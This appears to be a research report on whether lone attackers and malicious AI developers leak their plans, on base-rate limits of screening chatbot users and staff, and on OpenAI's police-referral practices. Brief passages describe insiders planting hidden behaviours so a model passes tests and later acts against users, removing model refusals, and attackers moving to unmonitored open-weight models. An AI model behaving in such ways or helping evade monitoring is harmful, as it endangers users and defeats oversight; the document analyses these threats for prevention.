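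Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, examined 55 cases from Europe and North America. They used biographies, court documents and news reports, plus Dutch police files for five of the cases. In this sample, 86 per cent had voiced their convictions to others. But only a third had voiced a wish to carry out an unspecified attack, and 26 per cent had disclosed a specific intention, such as killing a particular person.

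Two other studies found that just under half of attackers leaked, but they defined leaking differently. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis and Pantucci, 2016) examined 120 European cases and counted disclosures of either extreme views or an intention to act. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) counted only disclosures of an intent to do harm. It examined 170 people who carried out mass public shootings with at least four deaths in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 had leaked, but only 35 had specifically threatened a shooting.

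| Study | Cases | Extreme views | Intent or wish to harm | Specific plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gill, Horgan and Deckert | 119 lone-actor terrorists | 79% | 64% | 58% |
| Schuurman and colleagues | 55 lone-actor terrorists | 86% | 33% (unspecified attack) | 26% |
| Ellis and Pantucci | 120 European lone-actor terrorists | 46%, views and intent combined | – | – |
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 US mass shooters | Not counted | 46% | 21% |

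The gap between 64 and 26 per cent probably comes more from differences in the questions than from differences in the attackers, because Schuurman and colleagues took 43 of their 55 cases from Gill, Horgan and Deckert's sample. Gill, Horgan and Deckert recorded whether family and friends were aware of the attacker's intent, which they might have worked out from his behaviour, while Schuurman and colleagues recorded what the attacker had communicated. When Schuurman and colleagues asked more loosely whether the attacker had given others the idea that he was involved in suspicious and possibly violent activity, the answer was yes in 58 per cent of cases, close to the earlier 64 per cent.

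Other differences matter less. Gill, Horgan and Deckert included some isolated pairs, in which each person would normally know the other's plans, while Schuurman and colleagues left pairs out. In 7 per cent of their cases, Schuurman and colleagues could not tell whether the attacker had disclosed a specific intention, so the share of their sample who did could be as high as 33 per cent. One researcher did all the coding for this second study, without a formal test of whether another would have reached the same answers.

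The 26 per cent figure is therefore the better guide to how often an attacker's own words would reveal a definite plan, while the 64 per cent figure better indicates how often somebody close to him suspects one.

### Who hears about it, and when

Attackers who reveal their plans mostly tell people they know. Peterson and colleagues found that 52 of the 79 mass shooters who leaked their plans did so in person and only 10 did so online. Fifteen told a colleague or boss and 14 told a wife or girlfriend, while three told a mental health professional and two told the police. These cases go back to 1966, so they probably understate how much people now reveal online.

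The audience for leakage also varies with ideology. According to Ellis and Pantucci, 45 per cent of leakage by religiously inspired attackers was to friends or family, compared with 18 per cent for right-wing attackers. Right-wing attackers were more likely to post on the internet, where 41 per cent of their leakage took place.

American court records suggest that people are more discreet about plans for an attack than about general support for a cause. The records cover 31 supporters of Islamic State who planned, carried out or helped with attacks between 2014 and 2019. Twenty-six of them revealed their support, intentions or plans to others. Of those who voiced general support for the group, 78 per cent did so online, compared with 44 per cent of those who revealed an intention to attack and 35 per cent of those who revealed details of a plan. They mainly shared these details with people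 they believed were fellow supporters.

Some of those apparent supporters worked for the FBI. Undercover agents or informants had been in contact with 22 of the 26, and the records don't show whether the FBI made contact because of a careless remark or prompted the remark. It is therefore unclear how many of them would have disclosed a plan unprompted. Nineteen of the 31 also worked in pairs or threes, so they were not strictly alone.

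Leakage often leaves plenty of time to react. Schuurman and colleagues found that it typically began years before the attack, and that most preparation started after the leakage had begun. Threats to the intended victims came later, about five months before the attack on average. Many of the dates were approximate, but the order of events is encouraging because a person who is still only talking may be easier to dissuade. The authorities already suspected 27 per cent of the sample of involvement in terrorism during the planning or preparation stage.

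A warning helps only if the person who hears it acts on it. Weeks before he killed Senator Robert Kennedy in 1968, Sirhan Sirhan told a refuse collector that he would do it, but the collector did nothing. Matti Saari, who killed ten people at a Finnish college in 2008, had told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his school and start shooting. She thought he was joking. Meloy and O'Toole consider untrained listeners the weak link because they explain such remarks away or assume that somebody else will report them.

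### Fame-seeking and cries for help

Meloy and O'Toole suggest several motives for revealing a secret attack beforehand, even though doing so seems self-defeating. These include excitement, a wish to frighten people, a desire for attention and anxiety about the coming violence. They doubt that most attackers who reveal their plans want somebody to stop them.

Among attackers' motives, the desire for fame has the best recent evidence of a link to revealing plans beforehand. In *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage* (August 2026), Hagy analysed data on 319 people who carried out terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. The data came from CNA, an American research organisation, and excluded Islamist attackers. Those who sought fame were about three times as likely as the others to reveal their plans explicitly, and those obsessed with mass violence were about seven times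 as likely.

Attackers counted as explicitly leaking their plans if they warned or threatened somebody, announced what they would do, or posted about it on social media, even during the attack. The count could therefore include someone who livestreamed the attack, which would be too late to prevent it. Hagy also filled in missing information with the most common answer to each question. That could distort the comparison if journalists had looked harder into the lives of attackers who wanted publicity.

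Peterson and colleagues, by contrast, reported no link between fame-seeking and leakage among mass shooters after allowing for other factors. But only 12 of the 170 shooters they studied had a known fame-seeking motive. Eight of those 12 (67 per cent) leaked their plans, compared with 45 per cent of the rest, and with so few fame-seekers even a real difference would be hard to detect.

They found stronger links with past counselling and with being suicidal before the attack, and interpreted leakage as a cry for help. This is plausible but hard to test with their data, because someone who has seen a counsellor has had one more person to tell and leaves one more record for researchers to find. The two explanations may also apply to different people, or to the same person at different times.

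### Why researchers object to "lone wolf"

*End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2017) describes a project that collected 125 cases of lone attackers from Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015. Most of the attackers had drawn their motives, and sometimes their practical skills, from contact with other extremists. Many ended up alone because they had poor social skills, had left a group or had failed to recruit anyone. David Copeland, who bombed London in 1999, may have tried to form a neo-Nazi cell first. The paper argues that the popular image of the "lone wolf" as a stealthy, capable killer with no ties to anyone comes from a few famous exceptions.

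The more detailed data on 55 attackers support this. Schuurman and colleagues found that 62 per cent had contact with other radicals, 31 per cent had at some point belonged to a radical group, and 29 per cent had help with their preparations. Most were also careless. Only 26 per cent took steps to keep the plot secret, only 6 per cent protected their data, and many stored weapons or explosives at home.

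This is a good reason to drop the word "wolf", but the threat model still applies, because a malicious developer may have plenty of friends and still act alone. The average attacker is also a poor guide to the worst case, since the exceptions matter most if one patient, secretive person could do more damage than a hundred careless ones.

### Attackers who gave little or no warning

Schuurman and colleagues conclude that lone actors who kept their plans secret are among the most dangerous. Their main examples are Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. These examples don't test the claim statistically, and Kaczynski's secrecy is better evidence of how long someone can avoid capture than of how many people he can kill.

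Mass shooters who leaked their plans, by contrast, killed 8.5 people on average, compared with 6.1 for those who did not. This doesn't show that leaking makes an attacker deadlier, because journalists investigate the worst shootings most thoroughly and so are more likely to uncover leakage in them, and because the sample excludes anyone who killed fewer than four people. Secrecy may help an attacker reach his target more than it raises the death toll once he is there.

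Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh on 27 October 2018, shows how late a warning can come. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026), he started planning in April and tried to avoid notice. He lived alone, had few social ties, and researched possible targets online, where no neighbour or passer-by could see him.

Bowers posted 627 times that year on Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Many of the posts were antisemitic, and some seemed to approve of killing Jews, but his only clear leakage of a plan to attack was a post about a minute before he went in. A study that records leakage only as yes or no would count him as a yes, although nobody could have acted on the warning in time.

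Andrew Kehoe, who bombed a school in Bath, Michigan, in 1927, is not known to have told anyone his plans. Meloy and O'Toole put the death toll at 45, most of them children. People noticed his preparations but found innocent explanations for them. Neighbours heard explosions on his farm, and colleagues saw how much time he spent at the school, where he worked as a handyman. An attacker who tells no one can therefore still give others a chance to stop him, if the attack takes visible work.

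### Hindsight and uneven records

Researchers nearly always study leakage after the event, when they know who attacked and what to look for. Once the speaker has killed someone, a bitter joke that nobody would have remembered looks like a warning. Amman and colleagues found that Bowers met 13 of the 18 criteria on Meloy's checklist for assessing possible terrorists. But they drew on searches of his home, trial evidence and interviews with him in custody, and acknowledge that outsiders could not reasonably have seen many of the signs.

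The choice of cases can also raise the rate. Schuurman and colleagues ranked the cases in the earlier sample by how much information existed about the planning and kept those with the most. This was reasonable, since coding 198 variables takes more detail than a short news story provides. But an attacker who argued with friends and posted online leaves a fuller record than one who told nobody, so this selection was probably more likely to exclude attackers who kept quiet.

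Other biases lower the reported rate of leakage. Leakage is missing from the public record if a frightened relative never mentions it, and studies of completed attacks leave out people whose leakage got them caught. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* compared 149 failed plots with 80 that went ahead. Leakage was significantly more common in the failed plots. The court records on Islamic State supporters fit this pattern, since only two of the 26 people who leaked began an attack, compared with three of the five who didn't leak. But the records exclude attackers who died, and five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

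A study can't show whether leakage predicts an attack without a comparison group, and few studies have one. *Identifying risk factors for Jihadist terrorist offenders committing homicide* found that 67 per cent of 21 homicide offenders had expressed an intention to commit their act, compared with 40 per cent of other jihadist offenders. Both groups were terrorist offenders, so the comparison is weak evidence about the general public. *The Base Rate Study* found that 23 per cent of the general public knew of somebody else's extremist ideology.

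Talk about carrying out violence seems to be a better warning sign than extreme opinions. *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* compared people who took extremist action offline with people who held extremist beliefs but did not. Online talk of violent action, capability and know-how distinguished the two groups, but expressing ideological views did not. The 79 and 86 per cent figures for extreme views are therefore much less useful as warnings than they first appear.

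### Would a malicious developer leak?

No published study seems to have measured how often people who build, alter or sabotage AI to cause harm reveal their plans beforehand. The rest of this section extrapolates from terrorists and mass shooters, whose aims and methods may be quite different.

A lone malicious developer differs most from other lone attackers in how he prepares. Schuurman and colleagues describe getting hold of weapons as the most revealing step towards an attack, and often an illegal one. Downloading an open-weight model is free, legal and extremely common, requires no seller and attracts no attention. It is also a far more ambiguous sign than buying a firearm, which is itself ambiguous, since only 47 per cent of the firearms in the study were bought specifically for an attack.

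This advantage lasts only as long as the project stays on a computer. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work, so suppliers or neighbours may notice something, as Kehoe's did. A purely digital attack may involve nothing visible until it begins. The attacker may also have less time in which to reveal his plans by accident if an AI agent does in days what once took months.

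Whether an attacker reveals a plan could depend as much on motive as on method. ChaosGPT's creator publicised the project, and the sellers of WormGPT and Xanthorox advertised because they needed customers. A person who wants neither fame nor money has less reason to tell anyone, and would be less likely to leak explicitly if Hagy's result carries over. But some programmers enjoy showing off difficult work, and pride in a clever tool might lead someone with no interest in being a famous killer to talk about it.

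Age may also affect whether attackers reveal their plans. Of the 21 mass shooters aged 20 or under, 18 (86 per cent) leaked their plans, compared with 41 per cent of older ones, and several of the people accused of building attack tools in Japan were teenagers. However, Ellis and Pantucci found no link between age and leaking among European terrorists, and bragging to friends about a hack is very different from confiding a plan to kill.

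A developer leaves other traces, such as forum posts, code repositories and chat logs, including anything he tells a chatbot. These are better evidence than someone's memory of a conversation, because they preserve the exact words and usually the date. But code is mostly evidence of ability. Somebody who publishes an uncensored model has shown that he can remove its refusals, and he may have a lawful reason for doing so. Under Meloy and O'Toole's definition, a repository is leakage only if it also communicates an intent to harm someone.

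Written traces could also miss the most important disclosures. The Islamic State supporters mostly shared their specific plans offline, and the mass shooters mostly spoke to people in person. If developers behave the same way, they are more likely to tell a friend or partner about a plan than to post it online. A developer who has nobody to tell, or who asks an AI system for help instead of a person, may never have such a conversation. If the AI model runs on a home computer, its chat logs stay there, and investigators will usually find them only after they have a suspect.

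An insider at an AI company is probably the developer most likely to give himself away by talking. He sees colleagues every day, and they know enough to recognise a suspicious technical question. Among the mass shooters, the odds of leaking their plans were about three times as high for those who attacked a workplace as for those who attacked the study's comparison locations. But a resentful employee who wants to corrupt a model may sound much like one who is just unhappy at work, and he doesn't need to bring a weapon to the office.

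## Can warning signs pick out the few real threats?

Warning signs can help rank people who have already worried somebody, but they can't pick a few attackers out of a large population. Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate test will mostly flag harmless people. AI companies face this problem when they scan conversations for signs of violence. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later committed a mass killing, but it didn't tell the police. It has since loosened its criteria for reporting people to the police. Its published rule covers the risk of harm to others but doesn't mention signs that somebody is building a harmful AI system.

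### Why most alarms are false

A test for dangerous people can miss a real attacker or flag a harmless person as dangerous, which is called a false positive. The detection rate is the share of attackers it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless people it flags. An investigator mostly wants to know how likely a flagged person is to be an attacker. That depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common attackers are among the people tested.

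Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged person is an attacker as *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. This divides the share of the population who are attackers and get flagged by the share who get flagged at all. When *b* is tiny, even a small *f* produces far more false alarms than there are attackers, because nearly everyone is harmless.

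Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, of whom 100 are plotting an attack. The provider has a test that detects 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 90 plotters and about 1.2 million harmless people, so a flagged user has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of being a plotter. For half of the flagged users to be plotters, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 13 million.

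Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, one of whom is a saboteur. It uses a test that detects 80 per cent of saboteurs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other people.

| | Chatbot users | Company staff |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1.2 billion | 5,000 |
| Real attackers | 100 | 1 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Attackers flagged | 90 | 0.8 on average |
| Harmless people flagged | About 1.2 million | About 250 |
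| Chance that a flagged person is an attacker | About 1 in 13,000 | About 1 in 310 |

The company's test is much less accurate than the chatbot provider's, but a person it flags is more likely to be a real threat, because one employee in 5,000 is a saboteur and only one user in 12 million is a plotter. However, a company with no saboteur would also get about 250 flags, so managers can't tell from the number of flags whether they have one.

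These figures are invented, and nobody knows how many plotters use a chatbot. Even if there were 1,000 plotters instead of 100, a flagged user would have only about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being one. The results could also be worse if the false-positive rate applies to each conversation rather than each person. At 0.1 per cent per conversation, a harmless user who has 200 conversations has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

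A provider can raise the share of real plotters among its suspects by checking flagged users again. Suppose human reviewers read all 1.2 million cases and refer 90 per cent of the plotters to a specialist team, along with 1 per cent of the harmless people. That leaves 81 plotters and about 12,000 others. If the specialist team is equally accurate, 73 plotters and 120 others remain, so about 38 per cent of the suspects are real plotters. At ten minutes a case, the first review would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 full-time staff for a year, which a large AI company could afford.

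The weak point is the assumption that each stage makes different mistakes. A novelist's realistic murder plan could fool the software, the reviewer and the specialist, because all three judge the same text. Each stage also misses some real plotters, for a total of 27 out of 100 in this example. In the process, strangers will have read the private conversations of more than a million harmless people.

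### How common the warning signs are

Most research on warning signs covers only known attackers, so it can be used to estimate the detection rate but not the false-positive rate. A review of 50 studies of violent extremism found that only six had a comparison group. To fill this gap, *The Base Rate Study*, published later, in 2020, asked ordinary people questions from a terrorism database.

The researchers surveyed 2,108 adults aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and Western Europe through a website that pays people to take part in research. They compared the answers with records of 125 lone-actor terrorists who planned attacks in the United States, Europe or Australia between 1990 and 2015.

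People may lie about sensitive matters, so the researchers also tried an indirect method. They gave two groups the same lists of harmless statements, added one sensitive statement to each of the second group's lists, and asked people only how many statements on each list applied to them. The difference between the groups' averages should show the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applied. But for 17 of the 25 sensitive statements, the longer list got the lower average, which implied, for example, that minus 40 per cent of people had talked to extremists online. The researchers gave up on this method and relied on the answers of 706 people they had asked directly.

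The terrorists were more likely than the general public to have a criminal conviction, a history of substance abuse, military experience, a diagnosed mental disorder or low self-control. They were also more likely to be out of work, to have had a recent crisis and to have become increasingly angry. On average, they had 2.7 of the recorded kinds of contact with extremism, such as talking to extremists or reading their propaganda, compared with 0.7 for the general public.

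The public was more likely than the terrorists to report other supposed warning signs, such as money trouble, bad relationships, a death in the family, childhood bullying and being disrespected. Ordinary people averaged 5.3 recent stresses of this kind, compared with 3.2 for the terrorists.

Even the signs that were more common among terrorists were far from rare in the general public. Of the people asked directly, 12.8 per cent had expressed a desire to hurt others, 19.6 per cent had looked at an extremist group's propaganda and 3.3 per cent had access to a stockpile of weapons. In a country with 50 million adults, 12.8 per cent would be 6.4 million people.

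By Bayes' rule, a person who shows one such sign is still very unlikely to be an attacker. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, or how many times as common the sign is among attackers as among everyone else. If every lone-actor terrorist had expressed a desire to hurt others, the ratio for that sign would be 1 ÷ 0.128, or about 8. The British police files suggest that roughly one person in 25 million carries out or plans lone-actor terrorism in a year. Someone who has expressed a desire to hurt others would then have at most about a 1 in 3 million chance of carrying out or planning such an attack in a year.

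Several signs together are more informative than one. If three independent signs each had a likelihood ratio of 8, their combined ratio would be 512. But signs such as substance abuse, criminal convictions and time in prison tend to occur in the same people, so multiplying their ratios exaggerates the evidence. The researchers recommend studying how factors combine, and conclude that no single factor easily separates terrorists from the public.

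The comparison has weaknesses. The people surveyed were not a representative sample, and they described their own lives, whereas the information on terrorists came mainly from court documents and news reports. A journalist will usually report an attacker's criminal record but may never learn that somebody broke a promise to him, and the researchers counted missing information as a "no". The terrorists may therefore have had more everyday troubles than the researchers recorded. This matters less for the main finding, because the public's answers alone show that many harmless people have supposed warning signs.

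### Ranking people who already cause concern

Threat assessors avoid part of the base-rate problem by starting with someone whom a relative, colleague or police officer has already reported. One of their tools is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), which the American psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed. Amman and colleagues applied its 18 criteria to the Pittsburgh synagogue attacker. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) reviewed the evidence for TRAP-18.

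Eight of the criteria are "warning behaviours", which suggest that the risk is rising now. They include preparing for an attack, growing more obsessed with a person or cause, identifying with previous attackers, leaking a plan and showing signs of desperation. The other ten describe the person's background and state of mind, including a grievance, an ideology that justifies violence, a failed career or a history of violent crime.

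A trained assessor marks each item as present or absent, and there is no cutoff score. If only background items are present, the person usually needs monitoring and regular review. A single warning behaviour is enough for active management, which may include interviewing the person and his family, checking records and planning for the safety of a school or workplace. Guldimann and Meloy add that three of the background items together (a grievance, an ideology and increasingly rigid thinking) probably justify active management too.

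Different assessors usually agree when they apply the list, though they can agree and still be wrong about who is dangerous. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.895 in a study of 22 European attackers and was 0.76 in an independent study of 58 American anti-government extremists.

The second study is also the best test of whether TRAP-18 works. Thirty of the 58 extremists had committed violent or dangerous acts, and 28 had committed only non-violent crimes. Their total scores classified 44 of them (75.9 per cent) correctly, compared with the 30 who would have been classified correctly if everyone had been labelled violent.

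That is a useful improvement in a group where about half the people are violent, but the tool would be useless for searching a whole population. Suppose it were right about 76 per cent of dangerous people and 76 per cent of harmless ones. In a group like this one, 77 per cent of the people it flagged would be violent. In the company with 5,000 staff and one saboteur, it would flag about 1,200 innocent employees. Guldimann and Meloy acknowledge that the low base rates of terrorism "preclude accurate prediction", and present TRAP-18 as a way to decide which known cases need attention first.

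Another study compared 33 North American attackers with 23 people whom the authorities had considered a security concern and managed successfully. The two groups differed on half of the 18 items. This comparison is closer to the choice an assessor faces, but some of the 23 might have attacked if nobody had intervened, and an assessor who intervenes early usually can't tell whether that prevented an attack.

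All of these studies were small and looked back at cases whose outcome was already known. Meloy took part in most of them, and Guldimann and Meloy warn that people who test tools they developed may be biased.

TRAP-18 may work less well for a lone malicious developer. In a sample of 111 lone-actor terrorists, researchers found detectable preparation in 93 per cent of the plots that the authorities stopped and 72 per cent of the attacks that went ahead. It is unclear whether the successful attackers were stealthier or luckier. The tool depends on somebody being able to see the preparation, and a person who alters a model at home may show very little. It is also designed for terrorism, so it would fit an ideological attacker better than someone who builds a harmful system for money.

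### The Tumbler Ridge case

A company that runs a hosted model can see things that friends and neighbours can't. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes checks much like those in the chatbot example. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. In the most serious cases, the company tells the police.

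In June 2025, an automated system flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because its staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for spotting returning banned users had missed. OpenAI gave the second account to the police.

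Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later, O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, set out its response in a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. She wrote that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts and made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. It could now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the June account to the police "if it were discovered today".

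O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" earlier, so OpenAI seems to have started loosening its criteria before the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts the company had already banned. If nobody reviewed those accounts again, the change could not have helped in this case, because OpenAI had already decided months before not to report the account.

She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated systems should be. OpenAI published its new rule in April and now notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not described a specific plan. NBC Palm Springs reports in *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) that families of the victims have sued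 the company, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the software picked out the right account among hundreds of millions, and people looked at it. If there was a failure, it was the decision not to call the police. To judge that decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned in the same period and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone, but O'Leary gave no figures. If there were thousands of such accounts and one killer, the decision may have been reasonable despite its terrible outcome, but if there were only ten such accounts, the reviewers should clearly have called the police.

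The requirement that a risk be imminent is harder to defend. About eight months passed between the ban and the killings. Schuurman and colleagues found that lone-actor terrorists typically began to reveal something years before they attacked, so a rule that requires an imminent threat will exclude many early warnings. The looser criteria help with vague plans but still include the word "imminent". Even a report in June 2025 might not have prevented the attack, since the police would have had to find enough evidence to act and then keep watching for months.

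This case is relevant because it tested whether a provider would recognise a dangerous customer and tell someone who could intervene. The attacker was not a lone malicious developer, and OpenAI has not suggested that this person built or altered an AI system.

### What OpenAI reports to the police

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. With the 1.2 billion users in the earlier example, that would be about one referral for every six million people. Even if everyone referred were harmless, very few users would have been wrongly suspected. But a process this selective could also miss many real threats.

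The figure can't show which of these is the bigger problem. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest or charge. OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria increased referrals. It also did not say how many users or conversations it had screened.

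OpenAI claimed that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom authorities accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Rijo recounts the case from a Kyrgyz news site's summary of BBC reporting, so some details may have changed in the retelling.

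According to that account, OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities arrested the farmer, held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter if they encouraged him or showed that he was writing fiction.

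The referral led to an arrest, but this does not prove that it stopped a killing. If the farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release, he was arrested around 20 June, before the third quarter began on 1 July, so the referral cannot be one of the 200.

OpenAI reports far more people for child abuse material than for violence. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the main American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Part of the reason is that software can match a known illegal image exactly, while a violent statement may be a plan, a joke, a story or an expression of anger.

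OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not said whether the reports will include the number of referrals by country or of accounts banned for violence. The most useful figures would be how many users each stage flagged, how many it dismissed, and what the police found when they followed up. Outsiders could then estimate what share of the people reported were false positives, but they still could not count the attackers OpenAI never flagged.

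### Should companies report more people?

The main argument for wider reporting is that a needless police visit is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous, but a missed attack can kill many people. Let *p* be the chance that a user is a real attacker, *B* the expected harm a report would prevent if he is, and *C* the harm it would do if he isn't. Reporting him does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*.

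If *B* is 1,000 times *C*, a company should report anyone with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attacker. In the chatbot example, a user with only an automated flag has a 1 in 13,000 chance, which is far too low. After one human review the chance is about 1 in 150, which is high enough. But if the police can stop only one in ten of the attackers they hear about, *B* is only 100 times *C*. The threshold then rises to about 1 in 100, and the company should no longer report the reviewed users. More reports could also reduce *B*, because officers who receive 12,000 names can't investigate them all properly.

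A second advantage of wider reporting is that the police may have information the company lacks. Suppose a reviewed user has a 1 in 150 chance of being an attacker, and the police find a recent complaint that he made threats. If such complaints are 20 times as common among attackers as among other flagged people, his chance rises to about 1 in 8. Neither the company nor the police would have had strong grounds for concern from their own information alone.

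Privacy is the most obvious objection. People tell chatbots about their anger, illnesses and marriages, and some do so because they can't face telling a person. If they expect a stranger to read the conversation and perhaps call the police, the people who most need help may stop asking for it. O'Leary acknowledged that the company has to balance public safety against the privacy of the vast majority, who use its tools responsibly.

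Wrongful suspicion is more likely to fall on crime writers, historians, security testers and people with violent intrusive thoughts, because they are more likely to write something alarming. A user can appeal against a ban from OpenAI, but an appeal won't undo a police visit or an arrest. An incomplete record could also make an innocent conversation look worse, as the Brazilian lawyer's complaint shows.

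Monitoring may also drive people to open-weight models that nobody monitors. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but it is probably uncommon among impulsive people. A patient developer who plans carefully is much more likely to switch, especially as he may want the weights anyway, although he would have to use a less capable model than the best hosted ones. A stricter provider might therefore end up watching mainly harmless users and careless attackers.

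Companies can respond to warning signs with milder measures than calling the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it shuts down a teenager's account over violence. These measures make more sense when most alarms are false, because a harmless person loses only a conversation. They do little to stop somebody who has already decided to attack and can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account shows. Stricter identity checks might make it harder to open another account.

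### Do reporting rules cover malicious development?

OpenAI's published test for referring a user to the police is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It does not mention signs that someone is building, altering or sabotaging an AI system to cause harm. The company's usage policies prohibit some related conduct, including developing weapons, destroying property or systems, and trying to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI can ban a user for any of these, but the test for police referral remains the same.

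A user who said he wanted patients to die and asked for help with a program to disable a hospital's equipment next week would presumably meet that test. Someone who spent six months assembling data to give an open model a dangerous skill might not, because the harm would not look imminent until the end. It is also unclear whether "harm to others" covers stolen data or a fraud tool. OpenAI may report such cases under other procedures, but its rule does not specify when.

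A rule that simply added technical warning signs would run into the base-rate problem again. If one of the thousand or more producers of uncensored models on Hugging Face were planning mass harm, reporting them all would give the police the names of about a thousand harmless people along with the one real threat. Most of those people would have done nothing illegal, and many are probably outside the country where the report was made.

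Technical work would be a much better warning sign if combined with a stated wish to hurt people, much as talk of violence is a better sign than extreme opinions. A referral rule could therefore cover users who both express an intent to harm and work on the means to do it, even if no attack is imminent. This would suit slow projects better than the present wording and would leave out most hobbyists and researchers.

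Such a rule would still depend on what the provider can see. Someone who alters an open-weight model at home might use a hosted one only to explain fine-tuning or debug his code, and those conversations could look like a student's.

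## Would staff screening stop a malicious insider at an AI company?

Screening would stop some malicious insiders, but most known insiders turned against their employer after joining, and a background check can't detect intentions formed later. Rules that require at least two people to copy or change a model are more promising, though few studies have measured how well they work. The known cases at AI companies involve stolen files, a disrupted training project, an unauthorised change to a chatbot's instructions and alleged recordings of executives' meetings. No insider is publicly known to have planted a hidden behaviour in a leading model.

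### What an insider could do

AI companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves and offer others only to approved organisations. Outsiders have gained access to a restricted model before, but an employee who works on one already has access. He may also be able to corrupt a model before its release, and the company would then deliver the altered version to all its customers. By contrast, someone who alters an open-weight model at home can only affect people who use his copy.

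Malicious insiders can do four main kinds of harm. They can steal weights, code or designs. They can spy, collecting information such as research plans, usually without changing any system. They can sabotage a model by damaging it or disrupting its training. They can also train a model to behave normally in tests and act against its users later.

A person who sabotages a model or plants a hidden behaviour is a lone malicious developer if nobody else directs him. A thief becomes one if he alters the stolen model to do harm. A spy normally doesn't build or alter anything. Early in a case, investigators may know what a person took but not why he took it or for whom.

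### When the motive forms

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) draws on known cases of people who betrayed an employer's trust. Most became active insiders after joining, and fewer joined with hostile intentions. Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure found the same pattern in more than 120 cases in its *CPNI Insider Data Collection Study* (2013). In 76 per cent of them, the insider acted on their own initiative after getting the job, while only 6 per cent had joined in order to do harm. The true share of infiltrators could be higher, because someone who plans a betrayal from the start may be harder to catch.

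The US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University studied 49 cases of computer sabotage for their *Insider Threat Study* (2005) and found that most of the saboteurs wanted revenge for something that had happened at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with a manager. Screening before hiring could not have revealed these grievances because they had not yet arisen.

### The steps of an insider-threat programme

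An insider-threat programme usually begins with checks on identity, qualifications, past employment and criminal record. These can catch a false identity or an obvious lie, but about 70 per cent of the saboteurs in the 2005 study had never been arrested. Many harmless applicants have a criminal record, so a company that rejected everyone with one would turn away good applicants and still hire most of the saboteurs.

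Continuing evaluation suits the problem better because it repeats the checks during employment and can detect changes since hiring, such as new debts, an arrest or unexplained foreign contacts. But most people in debt never betray anyone, and saboteurs are so rare that nearly everyone the checks flag will be innocent. Martin and Mercer describe personnel security as an immature discipline and find only limited evidence for many of its established practices.

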